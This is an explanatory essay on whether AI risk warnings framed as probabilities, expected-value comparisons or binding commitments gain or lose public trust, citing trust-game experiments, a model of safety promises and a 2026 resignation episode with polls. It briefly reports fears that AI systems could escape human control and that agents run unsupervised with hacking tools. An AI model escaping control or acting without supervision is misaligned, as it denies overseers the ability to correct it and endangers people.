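# Presenting AI risk arguments as calculations or as commitments

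## What it means to argue by calculation or by commitment

People who warn the public about artificial intelligence (AI), and people who build it, have to justify choices about whether to train a system, release it, slow down or stop. They tend to do this by calculation or by commitment. A calculation justifies a choice by weighing probabilities, harms and benefits. A commitment is a public statement that binds the speaker to do or not do something, apart from stated exceptions, even if a later calculation would justify breaking it.

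Many AI researchers think that future systems could escape human control or help someone design a biological weapon, and that either could end in human extinction. They often express this worry as a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, which insiders call p(doom). Definitions vary, so two people's figures may not describe the same event. Axios lists some of these figures in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI systems with human intentions, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and set off a public dispute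 about such odds.

How someone argues affects whether people trust them. *Why We Love Moral Rigidity*, in Scientific American, describes experiments in which participants entrusted less money to people who would push one man to his death to save five others. The trust penalty is the loss of trust a person suffers for reasoning about harm in cost-benefit terms.

### One worry in four forms

Suppose a speaker fears that a company will build an AI system nobody can control, and that the system will kill everyone. The speaker can present that fear to an audience in four ways.

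| Form | The worry in that form | What would show it false or broken |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years." | Signs that the speaker does not believe it, or has poor grounds for it |
| Expected-value comparison | "Delaying the next model by a year would save more lives, on average, than it would cost." | A wrong probability, a wrong value or a missing option that reverses the ranking |
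| Replacement argument | "If we stop, a less careful company will build the same system." | Evidence that others would have built it later, never, or just as safely |
| Commitment | "We will not train a stronger model until outside testers confirm that we can shut this one down." | Training the stronger model without that confirmation |

A probability of extinction is unusually hard to refute. If someone gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, survival would not prove them wrong, because they gave it a 90% chance, and extinction would leave nobody to check. People normally judge forecasters on many forecasts, by seeing whether events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. A critic can therefore examine only the speaker's reasons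 and sincerity. The number alone also doesn't imply any course of action, and it becomes part of a calculation only when someone uses it to defend a choice.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives the example of an act with a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of one worth −3. Its expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2, so the act is better than doing nothing. If the chance of the good outcome were only 37%, the expected value would be −0.04 and doing nothing would be better.

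The same thing happens when the calculation counts lives. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. In a world of eight billion people, that saves 80 million lives in expectation, while 20 million people die because new medicines arrive late. Delay then saves far more lives than it loses. If it cuts the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, it saves 16 million lives, which is fewer than it loses. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, so critics of the comparison will usually dispute its inputs rather than its arithmetic.

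The replacement argument is the claim that abstaining from something changes nothing, or makes things worse, because someone else will do it anyway. Anthropic applies this argument to itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's statement of the values it wants its AI models to have, calls its decision to develop a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. The argument depends on at least two claims: that if Anthropic had stayed out, others would have reached the same point at about the same time, and that they would have taken less care. It also depends on Anthropic's presence not having sped up its rivals. Evidence about how companies respond when one of them pauses, or about which companies take which precautions, is relevant but can't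 settle the argument, because nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

Someone who makes a commitment is promising to do something, not predicting what will happen. A commitment can be unwise or insincere, but an audience mainly wants to know whether the speaker keeps it, and can judge that from the speaker's conduct. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic's leaders are accused of breaking or quietly walking back commitments on safety. A reader can test that charge by comparing what the company promised with what it did, if the promise was specific enough.

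### Consequences and rules

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. On a rule-based, or deontological, view, some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better result. A consequentialist judging an AI company will ask whether its work makes catastrophe more or less likely on balance. Someone who reasons from rules may answer that nobody has the right to expose strangers to a risk of death without their consent, and that what rivals would do is irrelevant.

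Consequentialists make commitments too. Nearly all of them recommend rules for everyday moral decisions, and Hooker explains why. People often do not know all their options, or the possible outcomes of each, how good or bad those would be, and how likely they are. The effort of finding out can outweigh the benefit. For example, a commuter who walks to work for months while researching two cheap bicycles loses more time than the better bicycle could save. People also make mistakes, especially in a hurry, and self-interest leads them to underrate the harm they do to others.

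Hooker's last reason is that if we knew other people would lie to us, rob us or break their promises whenever they had convinced themselves that it would do more good than harm, we would put much of our effort into protecting ourselves and would believe very little of what they said. Rules against violence, theft, lying and promise-breaking help prevent this. The reasoning applies fairly strongly to an AI company, which profits from releasing a model and makes its own estimate of the danger, one that outsiders can rarely check. A consequentialist in charge of such a company could decide that binding it in advance would have better consequences than deciding each case on its merits.

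A rule can be worth having even if it never picks out the best act. Hooker imagines two ways of deciding, each used for a thousand choices. One produces 990 ideal choices and ten disasters, while the other produces a thousand choices that are all slightly less than ideal. The second may well do more good overall. This argument is strong for anyone worried about irreversible accidents, since a single disaster might outweigh everything gained from the other choices.

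A consequentialist who makes promises still faces a problem with exceptions. Hooker's best set of rules includes one that overrides the rest when disaster threatens. That rule seldom applies in ordinary life, but people who work on extinction risk may think disaster is always threatening, and the rule could then excuse breaking any promise. A commitment in this field therefore needs its exceptions written down beforehand.

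The other difficulty is that someone who follows a rule for its results may still think that keeping it today is a mistake. Hooker describes an employee who truthfully tells her boss that she left work early, although a lie would have gone undetected and spared them both some friction. An act-consequentialist, who judges each act by its own consequences, must say that her act was wrong even though she used the right method to choose it. A rule-consequentialist judges the act by whether the best set of rules permits it, and so thinks she did nothing wrong. *Rule Consequentialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes an early version of this view from George Berkeley, who held in 1712 that human welfare decides what the rules should be, and that people should then act on the rules directly. An audience that hears a promise from someone known for calculating consequences has some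 reason to ask which of these views the speaker holds.

Askell and colleagues weigh the same choice in deciding how to guide an AI model. Clear rules make conduct predictable and violations easy to spot, and they don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. But they fail in situations their writers did not foresee. Anthropic generally prefers judgment for its models, but uses rules where errors would be very harmful or where individual judgment may not be robust enough. Both conditions plausibly hold when a company judges the safety of its own products.

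### Competence, honesty and goodwill

"Trust" covers several attitudes, and a speaker can gain one while losing another. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important to us, whether or not we can monitor it. They trace it to ability (whether a speaker knows the subject), integrity (whether the speaker tells the truth and keeps to decent principles) and benevolence (whether the speaker wishes the audience well). Aristotle's *Rhetoric* lists much the same qualities. Mayer and colleagues hold that each quality can vary independently and that the lack of any one can undermine trust.

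Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, tested whether laypeople draw these distinctions when they judge scientists. They showed 137 people, most of them graduates recruited in Germany, descriptions of six people who might have written a blog post on neurology, and asked for ratings on seven-point scales. A medical student in his third semester scored 3.80 for expertise and 4.62 for integrity. A neurologist who had withheld findings that contradicted his earlier results scored 4.75 for expertise and 2.40 for integrity. So participants could judge someone both knowledgeable and dishonest. They separated honesty from goodwill less clearly. The same neurologist scored only 2.51 for benevolence, though his description gave no hint of his intentions towards anyone. The people described were fictional and simply drawn, whereas real speakers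 give mixed signals. Still, an AI company that loses its reputation for honesty should probably not expect people to keep giving it credit for good intentions.

A moral judgment can make a person seem warmer but less competent, or the reverse. Rom, Weiss and Conway (2017), in *Judging those who judge*, asked participants to rate people who had responded to dilemmas in which causing harm produced the best outcome. Those who refused to cause the harm seemed warmer and less competent than those who accepted it. Participants preferred the refusers as paediatricians and the accepters for hospital management. Jin and Peng (2020), in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, found the same association among Chinese college students. Warmth is not quite the same as goodwill, and a trolley-style dilemma differs greatly from AI policy, but the results give speakers reason to consider which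 kind of trust they need. A ministry that wants a risk assessment may value competence, while people deciding whether to let a company proceed also need to believe that the company cares what happens to them.

### Advocates, researchers and lab leaders

Who is speaking changes what a sentence means. Take "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone."

When an advocate makes a claim about AI risk, listeners expect a request for action to follow. For example, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that he had not answered the most essential question of what people are supposed to do about it.

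A researcher who gives a probability for an AI risk is reporting a belief. Colleagues may take the figure to mean little more than "unlikely, but far from impossible", but outsiders tend to take it as a finding. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most probabilities people meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure, and that listeners assume the same of an expert's figure. A client would feel misled if a financial adviser quoted a 0.05% chance of ruin and later admitted to guessing, even if the guess had been sincere.

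When a lab leader gives a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, the statement is also an admission, because the lab leader helps to impose the risk. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would want to know why Boeing was still building the aircraft, not how well founded the estimate was. Some people dismiss lab leaders' warnings as hype or a bid for favourable regulation. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey is good evidence that the worry is widespread outside the companies, but it doesn't explain why someone who shares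 the worry should go on building AI.

The other forms of argument also work differently depending on who makes them. An advocate who says that someone else will build the system anyway weakens their own request to stop, whereas a lab leader almost has to make that claim. A lab leader's commitment can restrain the dangerous activity itself, while an advocate or a researcher can usually promise only personal conduct, such as refusing a job or publishing a result.

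People do not always fit one role. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall describes Hubinger as a senior researcher at a company racing to build the systems he fears, so the public could take his figure as a report or as a confession. Coxon became an advocate by resigning. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, joined OpenAI's board the same week he warned of losing control of AI, so he now speaks with some responsibility for a company.

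Speakers who know how a number will sound can avoid giving one. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, which could mean 2% or 40%. The omission may not be deliberate, but people do manage the impressions they give. *The strategic moral self*, by Rom and Conway, found that people foresaw how their answers to moral dilemmas would make them look, and shifted their public answers, but not their private ones, to seem warm or competent as the situation required. If a lab leader privately expects a one-in-four chance of disaster but speaks publicly only of firm promises, listeners don't have the estimate they need to judge whether the promises are enough. Giving a number can also backfire. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) wrote that Hubinger's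 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and a reader who accepts that has little reason to ask what he is afraid of.

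## Judging whether the trust penalty applies to a statement

Psychologists find the trust penalty most reliably when someone defends instrumental harm, which means harming some people as a means of benefiting others. They find a much smaller penalty, and sometimes a gain in trust, when someone argues that strangers matter as much as family. Statements about AI risk rarely match either case exactly, so a speaker has to judge which one a draft sentence resembles. Mentioning a probability or a downside does not by itself make a speaker lose trust.

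### Harming some people and helping everyone

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports five studies on sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which killing one person would save several. Participants learned what another person thought should happen and then judged that person. They rated people who rejected the killing as more moral and trustworthy, and sent them more money in trust games. In a trust game, one player decides how much of a small sum to send to a second player, the experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to send back. The first player therefore risks losing money if the second player is untrustworthy.

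In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) set out to separate two things that consequentialists accept: instrumental harm and impartial concern, or counting everyone's welfare equally even when one's own family loses out. They ran four studies with 2,086 online participants. The largest, with 953 people, used two stories about each. In one story about instrumental harm, Amy could discover which of several substances was a vaccine by injecting them into lab assistants, which would kill people but save many more. In one about impartial concern, she could give $500 to a polio vaccination charity or to her grandson, who needed his car fixed. Each participant read another person's verdict on one story, with a short reason, and could send that person up to 30 cents.

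| Average result | Rejects the killing | Endorses the killing | Favours family | Favours strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality and trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.55 | 4.37 | 5.10 | 5.04 |
| Money sent (cents) | 20.1 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Suitability as a friend (1–7) | 5.59 | 4.31 | 5.39 | 4.78 |
| Suitability as a political leader (1–7) | 4.33 | 3.97 | 4.08 | 4.46 |

Endorsing the killing lowered people's morality ratings by 1.04 standard deviations, which is a large effect in psychology. It lowered the amount of money participants sent them by only 0.23 standard deviations, and that effect came entirely from the vaccine story. Participants did not send significantly less to people who would push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, perhaps because online participants have seen that dilemma too often.

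The next study, with 485 people, replaced the trust game with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. After the vaccine story, 73% of participants cooperated with someone who had rejected the killing, and 57% with someone who had endorsed it. After the charity story, the rates were 71% and 72%, so impartial concern made no difference.

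The penalty also depended on who was judging. Across both stories, participants who had given the non-consequentialist answer cooperated with 73% of partners who agreed with them and 55% of those who did not. Participants who had given the consequentialist answer made no significant distinction between partners who agreed and those who did not. AI researchers who are used to comparing expected values may therefore be a poor test audience for a statement meant for the public.

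In the last study, with 456 people, Everett and colleagues checked whether the wording of the verdicts explained the results. In the earlier studies, people who rejected the killing acknowledged that it would save more lives, while people who endorsed it mentioned no objection. The researchers removed the acknowledgement, leaving a flat statement that killing is wrong regardless of the consequences. The penalty remained, but the gap in moral ratings was 0.74 standard deviations, compared with 1.49 for the same story in the previous study. The comparison is loose because different people took part in each study, but a rule may sound better from someone who admits that following it saves fewer lives. Admitting difficulty also seems to help people who endorse the killing. In the 2016 studies, those who said they found the decision hard lost less trust, though they still lost some.

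In this last study, participants also rated people who endorsed the killing at 5.38 out of 7 for strategic motives, compared with 2.43 for those who rejected it, and saw both as about equally altruistic. The person giving the verdict had nothing to gain from it, so someone who argues for instrumental harm can sound scheming even when they are disinterested. Rom and colleagues had found that people who accept harm seem more competent, but they seemed less competent in two of these studies and equally competent in the third.

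Participants mostly penalised impartial concern in close relationships. In all four studies, they thought someone who put strangers before family would be less loyal and a worse friend and spouse. But in the first two they thought the same person would make a better president, and in the other two they saw no difference. Everett and colleagues suggest that people want a friend to favour them and a leader to be fair to everyone.

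*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test, which measured how much 23,929 people in 22 countries trusted leaders who took different positions on dilemmas from the COVID-19 pandemic. Leaders who endorsed instrumental harm, for example by giving younger patients priority for scarce ventilators, lost trust. Leaders who endorsed impartial concern, for example by sending medicine wherever it would do most good instead of reserving it for their own citizens, gained trust. This is probably the most useful of these experiments for AI, because the dilemmas were real policy questions and the speakers held public office. It suggests that an advocate can safely say that AI endangers people everywhere and that all their lives count equally, but risks losing trust by adding that some of those people should suffer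 for the sake of the rest.

### Why calculating can cost trust

People can also distrust someone who calculates before doing a good deed. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of asking colleagues to proofread a paper. We are impressed by those who agree at once and a little suspicious of those who ask how many pages it has. We suspect that someone who checks how much work a favor takes will refuse when it takes a lot. Hoffman and colleagues model this intuition as a two-player game. To see how it might apply to AI, suppose that player 1 is a company that has promised to run safety tests before each release, and player 2 is a regulator that can stop cooperating with it. Each round has four steps.

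1. A sealed envelope holds the profit that the company would make by skipping the tests. This temptation is low (L) with probability p, and high (H) otherwise.
2. The company opens the envelope or leaves it shut, and the regulator sees which.
3. The company runs the tests or skips them. Running them earns the company a and the regulator b. Skipping them earns the company L or H, both of which are more than a, and gives the regulator a negative payoff, d.
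4. The regulator ends the relationship or continues it. If it continues, there is another round with probability w.

A company that always runs the tests can expect to earn a + wa + w²a and so on, which adds up to a/(1 − w). Now suppose that the regulator walks away from any company that opens the envelope. Once a company has looked, it has nothing left to lose and might as well skip the tests whatever it finds, which earns it pL + (1 − p)H on average. Leaving the envelope shut and running the tests is therefore the company's best choice if

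a/(1 − w) ≥ pL + (1 − p)H.

When this holds, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the arrangement is an equilibrium.

The numbers in this example are invented. The company earns 2 from each tested release, and the chance of another round is 0.8, so the relationship is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. Skipping the tests is worth 5 in nine rounds out of ten and 40 in the tenth, perhaps because a rival is about to launch. The average temptation is 4.5 + 4 = 8.5, which is less than 10, so the company keeps its promise as long as it doesn't check how much it would gain by skipping the tests in that round. If the regulator let it check, it would skip the tests whenever it saw 40. If each tested release is worth 2 to the regulator and each untested one is worth −30, the regulator would then expect 1.8 − 3 = −1.2 per round, and would do better not to deal with the company.

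The arrangement fails if the chance of another round falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, because the relationship is then worth about 6.7, too little to make keeping the promise worthwhile. A company is in roughly this position if it expects the race to build powerful AI to end soon and has little to gain from anyone's trust afterwards. Mutual distrust is also always an equilibrium, since a company gains nothing by keeping promises to a regulator that will leave anyway.

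Looking does no harm in two situations. If the high temptation were 9 instead of 40, the company would run the tests even after opening the envelope, because the relationship is worth 10. If the regulator lost 10 instead of 30 from an untested release, it would still gain an average of 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 per round from a company that kept its promise only when the temptation was low. Neither situation fits a company that could earn a fortune from a release that might cause a catastrophe.

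Hoffman and colleagues also distinguish between what the speaker stands to lose and what everyone else does. We want politicians to consider how many people are likely to die before they invade a country, but not how many votes they would gain or lose. By the same reasoning, an AI company should lose little trust for estimating how many people its model might hurt, and more for working out what it would give up by keeping a safety promise before deciding whether to keep it.

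Their model doesn't fully explain the results for sacrificial dilemmas, because someone who thinks that Amy should inject the lab assistants gains nothing from that judgment. Everett and colleagues offer a related explanation, which is that people prefer to deal with someone who recognises rights and duties because anyone who would sacrifice a stranger for a better overall outcome might also sacrifice a friend or business partner.

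*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in two experiments with real money. In the first, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before deciding. In the second, the researchers timed how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted these uncalculating cooperators more, and they were right to, because the cooperators behaved more honourably when someone relied on them.

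Later work supports only part of this. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran five experiments with 13,073 people in Britain. In the one closest to Jordan and colleagues' first experiment, participants could pay up to 10 pence to help someone whom another player had cheated, and could check the exact price first. Checking was more common when nobody would know about it (78%) than when an observer would find out (69%). Helpers who had not checked were more trustworthy in the trust game that followed, returning 48.7% of the money they received, compared with 43.5% for those who had checked. But observers sent only slightly more of their money to helpers who had not checked (63.4%) than to those who had (60.6%). That difference could be due to chance, although a Bayesian analysis of the same data favoured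 a real effect. Among participants who understood the rules best, the gap was larger (68.3% against 62.7%) and statistically significant.

Engeler and Raihani also tested helpers who checked how much good their help would do instead of what it would cost them. Observers sent these helpers 61.5% of their money and sent 63.1% to helpers who had not checked, which is not a significant difference. This fits the view that people mind less when someone calculates the effects on others, but the penalty for checking one's own costs was so small that the experiments can't really show a contrast.

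Another reason for caution about Jordan and colleagues' findings is that FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work and marks it as failed. The atlas entry has the same title as the paper, *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. The attempt was one of 26 replications of online experiments that Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) reported in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. Fourteen of the replications succeeded, and the effects averaged 45% of their original size. Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one result from each paper, so the failure may not apply to everything that Jordan and colleagues reported. Still, a speaker should expect the effect of calculating one's own costs to be small, and much weaker than the effect of endorsing instrumental harm.

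Calculation can also make a person harder to predict. *The search for predictable moral partners* (Turpin, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies with about 2,000 Americans and 81 Dani people in Papua. Participants judged someone who sacrificed one person for the greater good to be less predictable and less moral than someone who refused. When the researchers made the first person's behaviour seem more predictable, participants no longer preferred the one who refused. This suggests that an audience may accept an argument by calculation if it can tell in advance what the speaker will do.

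Outsiders find it especially hard to predict someone whose excuses they can't check. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, modeled this problem mathematically. People decide whether to contribute to a common good, and some face genuine hardship that would make contributing wasteful. Under a flexible norm, others still trust anyone who appears to have had a good excuse for not contributing. Under a rigid norm, they trust only those who contributed. The model measures patience from 0 to 1 by how much a person values future benefits relative to immediate ones. Suppose that contributing means giving up 0.5 and that keeping the next partner's trust is worth 2. Under the rigid norm, anyone whose patience is at least 0.5/2 = 0.25 contributes in normal times. If selfish people have a 40% chance of passing for hardship cases under the flexible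 norm, the threshold rises to 0.5/(0.6 × 2), or about 0.42. People whose patience falls between the two thresholds therefore contribute in normal times only under the rigid norm.

The rigid norm is wasteful because it pushes some very patient people to contribute even when they lose more than everyone else gains. Lie-Panis and colleagues expect flexible norms among friends and where excuses are easy to verify, and rigid ones among strangers and where trust is low. When an AI company says exceptional circumstances forced it to release a model early, it is usually speaking to strangers who can't verify the excuse.

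### Applying the findings to AI risk

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people trust a speaker more or less when the speaker presents an argument about AI risk as a calculation rather than as a commitment. Myers and Everett (2025) studied a different question, trust in machines that give moral advice.

Applying the existing results to AI involves some guesswork. In the sacrificial dilemmas, someone is certain to die, and that death is the means of saving the others. A company that releases a risky model exposes everyone, including its own staff and the people it hopes to help, to a chance of harm, and the harm would be a by-product. Listeners might forgive that more easily because the speaker shares the danger, or less easily because so many people could die. Participants also judged strangers from a sentence or two, with a few cents at stake, whereas the public already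 has opinions about AI companies. And they judged individuals, so the results may not apply to a statement a company issues in its own name.

### A test for a draft sentence

Four questions can help a speaker judge how much a sentence is likely to reduce an audience's trust. The answers don't show whether the argument is sound, and a sentence that is likely to reduce trust may still be true and worth saying.

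1. Does the sentence only forecast a harm, or does it justify imposing one? The people who lost trust in these experiments had recommended an act or a policy. Someone who gives only a probability has not done that.
2. Who would bear the harm? The penalty is largest when the speaker would harm some people to benefit others. Everett and colleagues point to earlier research in which people judged causing harm more severely than failing to help, so a policy that leaves some people without a benefit should cost less trust than one that injures them.
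3. Does the speaker gain? Hoffman and colleagues' model gives listeners a reason to distrust someone who weighs a promise against personal profit. A speaker without such an interest has less to explain, but Everett and colleagues' results on motives suggest that listeners may still suspect a strategy.
4. Would the speaker's conduct change if the numbers moved slightly? In the earlier example of a year's delay, the balance of lives tips when the cut in extinction risk is 0.25 percentage points. A company that relied on this comparison would wait if it estimated the cut at 0.3 points and release the model if it estimated 0.2, and nobody outside the company could predict which.

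Here is how three invented sentences compare.

| Sentence | Forecast or justification | Who bears the harm | Speaker's gain | If the numbers moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate: "A halt would cost some patients a cure, but it would save far more lives than it cost." | Justifies a loss | Patients who would have had the cure | Usually no profit | The demand for a halt might weaken |
| Researcher: "I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years." | Forecast | Nobody, as a result of the sentence | Little, unless an AI company pays the researcher | Only the forecast would change |
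| Lab leader: "Our next model carries some risk to the public, but it will save more lives than it endangers, so we are releasing it." | Justifies exposing people to danger | Members of the public who never agreed to it | Revenue and a lead over rivals | The company might not release |

The researcher's sentence should attract little or no trust penalty. That would change if the researcher added that 10% is low enough to justify carrying on. Even without that addition, people may be somewhat suspicious of a researcher who works for an AI company, as Hubinger does.

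The advocate's sentence is harder to judge. The advocate accepts that some patients will die who might have lived, and defends this by comparing totals, which is close to what participants disliked in the sacrificial dilemmas. But a halt would withhold a benefit from these patients rather than use them to save others, and the advocate normally makes no money from it, so the penalty is probably modest. Acknowledging the patients seems wise as well as honest, because participants thought much better of people who rejected the killing if those people admitted the harm of refusing.

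The lab leader is the most exposed of the three to the trust penalty. The leader is justifying a danger to people who never agreed to it, the company profits, and the decision depends on an estimate that outsiders can't check. Saying what result would have stopped the release would help, because listeners could then predict what the company will do next time. Deleting the comparison would not make the company more predictable if it still decided by the same calculation.

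## Stating a probability of extinction

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and gave his own estimate of the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade as more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, also backed Coxon and wrote that the more senior people at AI companies are, the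 more they worry.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, far more than similar warnings from researchers who left AI companies earlier. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about one million. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres had made people more receptive. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Cascades spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right.

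Readers disagreed about what Hubinger had done. Axios reported that people outside the AI companies increasingly heard a safety warning, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Others thought Hubinger had made a terrible public relations blunder, or that Anthropic was using fear as marketing shortly before selling shares to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), critics accused both companies of exaggerating their products' power to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors.

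Coxon answered the charge of marketing by telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity in the company would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, so his answer is a better defense against the charge of promoting Anthropic than of promoting the AI industry. Hubinger could not give the same answer because he stayed at Anthropic.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that Anthropic's employees were admitting to building what they regarded as a weapon of mass destruction, which they probably couldn't keep from going off, and that they had no interest in stopping work on it. He doesn't think today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent and wipe out humanity. His complaint was about conduct, and he wanted the companies to stop developing agents that run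 for days without supervision and with access to hacking tools.

Newport's headline describes the post unfairly, because a threat usually comes with a demand and Hubinger made none. The lack of a demand also helps explain why people could read the post in so many ways. Hubinger gave a number and admitted that his employer had no plan, but in the sentences that newspapers quoted he didn't say what anyone should do about it, so readers had to work out for themselves why he was telling them.

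### What the polls found

The first large poll came within a week, when Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who issue such warnings believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

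These answers don't show how many people agreed with Hubinger, because someone who accepted a 10% chance of extinction could reasonably have called it moderate or significant.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents gave both answers. A lab leader who warns of extinction is therefore speaking to many people who already share the concern but don't trust lab leaders. The poll can't show whether such warnings caused any of that distrust.

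Several earlier polls help to answer that. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a March poll in which Quinnipiac had asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Pew Research Center, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and YouGov (2026), in a May poll, had asked whether AI was moving too fast. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a similar question after the episode. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, in its *National AI Toplines* (2025). YouGov (2025) had asked about concern that AI would cause the end of the human race.

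| Subject | Before the episode | After the episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Bloomberg, March 2026: 55% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026: 53% |
| AI is moving too fast | Pew Research Center, February 2026: 63%; YouGov, May 2026: 71% | Bull, October 2026: 64% |
| Distrust of AI companies or their leaders | Demand Progress, November 2025: 70% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026: 74% |
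| Concern about human survival | YouGov, June 2025: 43% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026: 73% |

Only the question about daily life had the same pollster and wording both times, and the answers barely changed. Opinion on the pace of AI also looks flat, and distrust was already high. The one big difference is in concern about survival, but YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", while Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to say yes to. The polls were also fifteen months apart, and the resignation was only one of many events in AI during that time.

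YouGov's figure had changed without any such episode. In 2023 a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and the figure was 43% when YouGov (2023) asked again that November. It had fallen to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, before it rose again. Concern is also a poor measure of how probable people think extinction is, because a person can be very concerned about an outcome they think extremely unlikely.

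How much people care may have changed. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Asking voters again to name their top issues would test the episode's effect better than asking another question about concern.

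Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found in June that 43% of adults thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, while 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public. A lab leader who states a probability of extinction and then proposes a law should therefore expect many listeners to assume that the estimate was meant to win support for the law.

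### Numbers, ranges and trust

Experts often fear that they will lose trust by admitting what they don't know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. The researchers gave participants facts on subjects such as global warming and immigration, and varied whether and how they mentioned uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers described it in words instead of figures.

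One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website in October 2019, when new British labour market figures came out. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, the format that worked best labelled the figure as an estimate and put a range after it, such as an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "between 3.7%–4.1%". Readers understood that the figure was uncertain and trusted it about as much as before.

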